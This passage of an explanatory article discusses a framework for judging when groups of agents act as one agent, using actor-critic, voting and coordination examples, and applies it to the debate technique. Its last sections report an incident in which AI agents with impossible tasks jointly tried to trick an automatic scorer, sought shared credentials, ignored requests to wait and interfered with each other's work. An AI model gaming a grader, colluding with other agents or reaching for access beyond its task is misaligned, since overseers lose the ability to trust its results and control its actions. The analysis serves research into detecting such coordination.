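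We can check this with numbers. Suppose that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The probability of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. An accurate critic predicts

- for action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26
- for action 1: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

so the actor chooses action 1. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. In both cases the pair chooses what a single agent would choose if it wanted the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction.

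An existing method for reading incentives off such diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, although the system clearly behaves as if it had one. The incentive does appear in the model of the pair, which resolves the discrepancy.

The result depends on which interventions can be translated into the one-agent model. That model leaves out the critic, so it cannot represent tampering with the critic. If somebody froze the critic's predictions at the wrong values, the actor would follow them and the pair would no longer pursue reward. The proof also assumes that the critic has already learned to predict perfectly.

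### When no new agent can appear

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if no member of a group ever changes its policy when other mechanisms change, the group is not an agent either, apart from a trivial kind described below. The proof assumes that every intervention on the simple model corresponds to one on the detailed model, and that the simple model does not merge different inputs to the group's decision.

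If the members respond to the same inputs in the same way in every context, so does the group, and a valid abstraction has to reproduce that. The condition about inputs rules out a problem we saw in the "leaking" system, where the chance of leaking from a merged state depended on the mixture of microstates inside it. Similarly, a group with merged inputs could seem to adapt its policy when only the mixture of those inputs had changed.

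If the three agents who always adopt the majority view have that rule built into them, they will follow it even when it leads to disaster, so the group does not pursue anything. The proposition does not directly cover the two-state description, which merges eight inputs into two, but the conclusion still holds because the states it merges have the same effect. The voting agents are not a collective agent under this definition, whichever rule they use and whatever their EI is.

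The result is harder to apply to language models, because whether a model adapts seems to depend on where the modeller draws the line between input and rule. Without retraining, a model applies one fixed rule to whatever it reads, so a modeller who treats all of that text as input could say that its policy never changes. If she treats the task description as one of the circumstances to which the policy responds, the same model adapts.

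### Five countries and three ways of voting

To measure how far a group resembles one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each. The citizens of each country vote on its level of pollution, q. Each citizen gains from the country's own pollution and suffers from the world total, Q:

utility = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The detailed model has every citizen playing against every other until nobody can gain by changing their vote. The simple model has only five players. It gives each country a utility function of the same form, with its own A, B and D, so that its best choice is

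q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences by lowering *a*, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate such changes into changes in the five countries' goals, using 1,000 examples, and tested its predictions on 500 others. The baseline predicts that pollution stays the same.

| Voting method | Error of the baseline | Error of the five-agent model | Improvement |
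|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.25 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.14 | 89% |
| Random dictator | 4.65 | 5.08 | −9% |

The errors are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, payments give citizens an incentive to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Median voting uses the middle vote. The third method lets one randomly chosen citizen decide.

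The 95% is less surprising than it looks, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form of the country's utility. This makes the five-agent model a perfect abstraction by construction, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The result for median voting is more informative, because a country run by its median voter very nearly behaves as if it had a utility function of this form, even though nothing guarantees that it will.

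The failure with random dictators has more than one possible cause. The ratio a/b, which largely determines how much pollution a citizen wants, can be more than three times as high for one citizen as for another, while the interventions lower a by only about a tenth on average. The choice of dictator therefore matters much more than the change in preferences, and no single prediction could be close every time. Each dictator is perfectly rational, and the country pursues that person's goal consistently until the next draw. The score shows that the country has no stable goal of its own, and that is a sensible reason to deny that it is one agent. Here the voting rule changes the verdict and, unlike with EI, does so because of what the country goes on to choose.

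### Shared goals and empty goals

Agents with the same goal do not always form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But if both agents are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair can get stuck there. The one-agent model does not allow this outcome, so it is not a valid abstraction.

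The result changes if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick 1, and the pair counts as one agent. So whether a group counts as one agent depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want. This could matter for copies of the same AI model, which may be able to predict each other well.

A more general weakness of the definition is that a constant goal fits anything. Somebody who finds all outcomes equally good acts rationally whatever she does. Every variable in a causal game, including the light switch, therefore counts as an agent with a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that such a description makes no false predictions but no informative ones either. They define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose policy differs between at least two contexts.

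This excludes the light switch but does not solve the problem, because the goal may still be constant. A committee that changed its policy with the phases of the moon would be a non-trivial agent even if it did not prefer any outcome to another. A goal gets its content from the behaviour it rules out. In the actor-critic example, the goal of reward allows only one of the two actions unless they are equally good, while a constant goal always allows both. The voting experiments avoid the problem by fixing the form of the countries' goals in advance and testing the predictions on new cases. Anyone who applies the framework to AI agents would have to do the same.

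### What a test of goals would need to know

Jørgensen and colleagues have not yet tried their method on language models, but they suggest some uses for it. One is in *debate*, a proposed safety technique in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate fails if the debaters secretly cooperate, so it would help to be able to show that they are not one agent.

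A test of the agents in the July incident would begin with a proposed goal. According to METR, the agents with impossible tasks wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. No such check existed, but much of their joint work, including the attack, came from attempts to get around it.

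That mistake suggests an experiment in which researchers tell the agents that nobody will check their methods. If the group is one agent whose goal is to pass, it should submit its answers and stop. If it wants more access to computer systems for its own sake, it should keep working. METR's evidence favours the first goal. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping their peers or the group. But an AI agent assigned these labels, and METR did not check them in detail. Stated reasons are also weaker evidence than behaviour under changed conditions.

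We would also have to compare the one-agent model with other models of the group, such as one in which each agent cares only about its own score. If that model were right, we would expect many agents to use the others' discoveries without contributing. METR did not notice this, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective." But another agent removed a device that would have helped the others, because the device might endanger its own result.

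A single agent should also not work against itself, but METR describes agents that ignored requests to wait, and one that found its files changed after it had asked the others to hold off. At other times the group restrained its members. When one agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher for access to some data, another refused, and the first obeyed.

A third possibility is that the group consisted of many separate agents, each inclined to help its peers. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. This model predicts generous sharing as well as the one-agent model does. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter could remove the coordinators and see whether other agents took over their work. Something like this happened on 12 July, when all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators stopped,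 and activity fell. But many other agents stopped at the same time, so the fall is weak evidence.

Testing any of these predictions would require running the agents again under changed conditions. METR could not do that with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.
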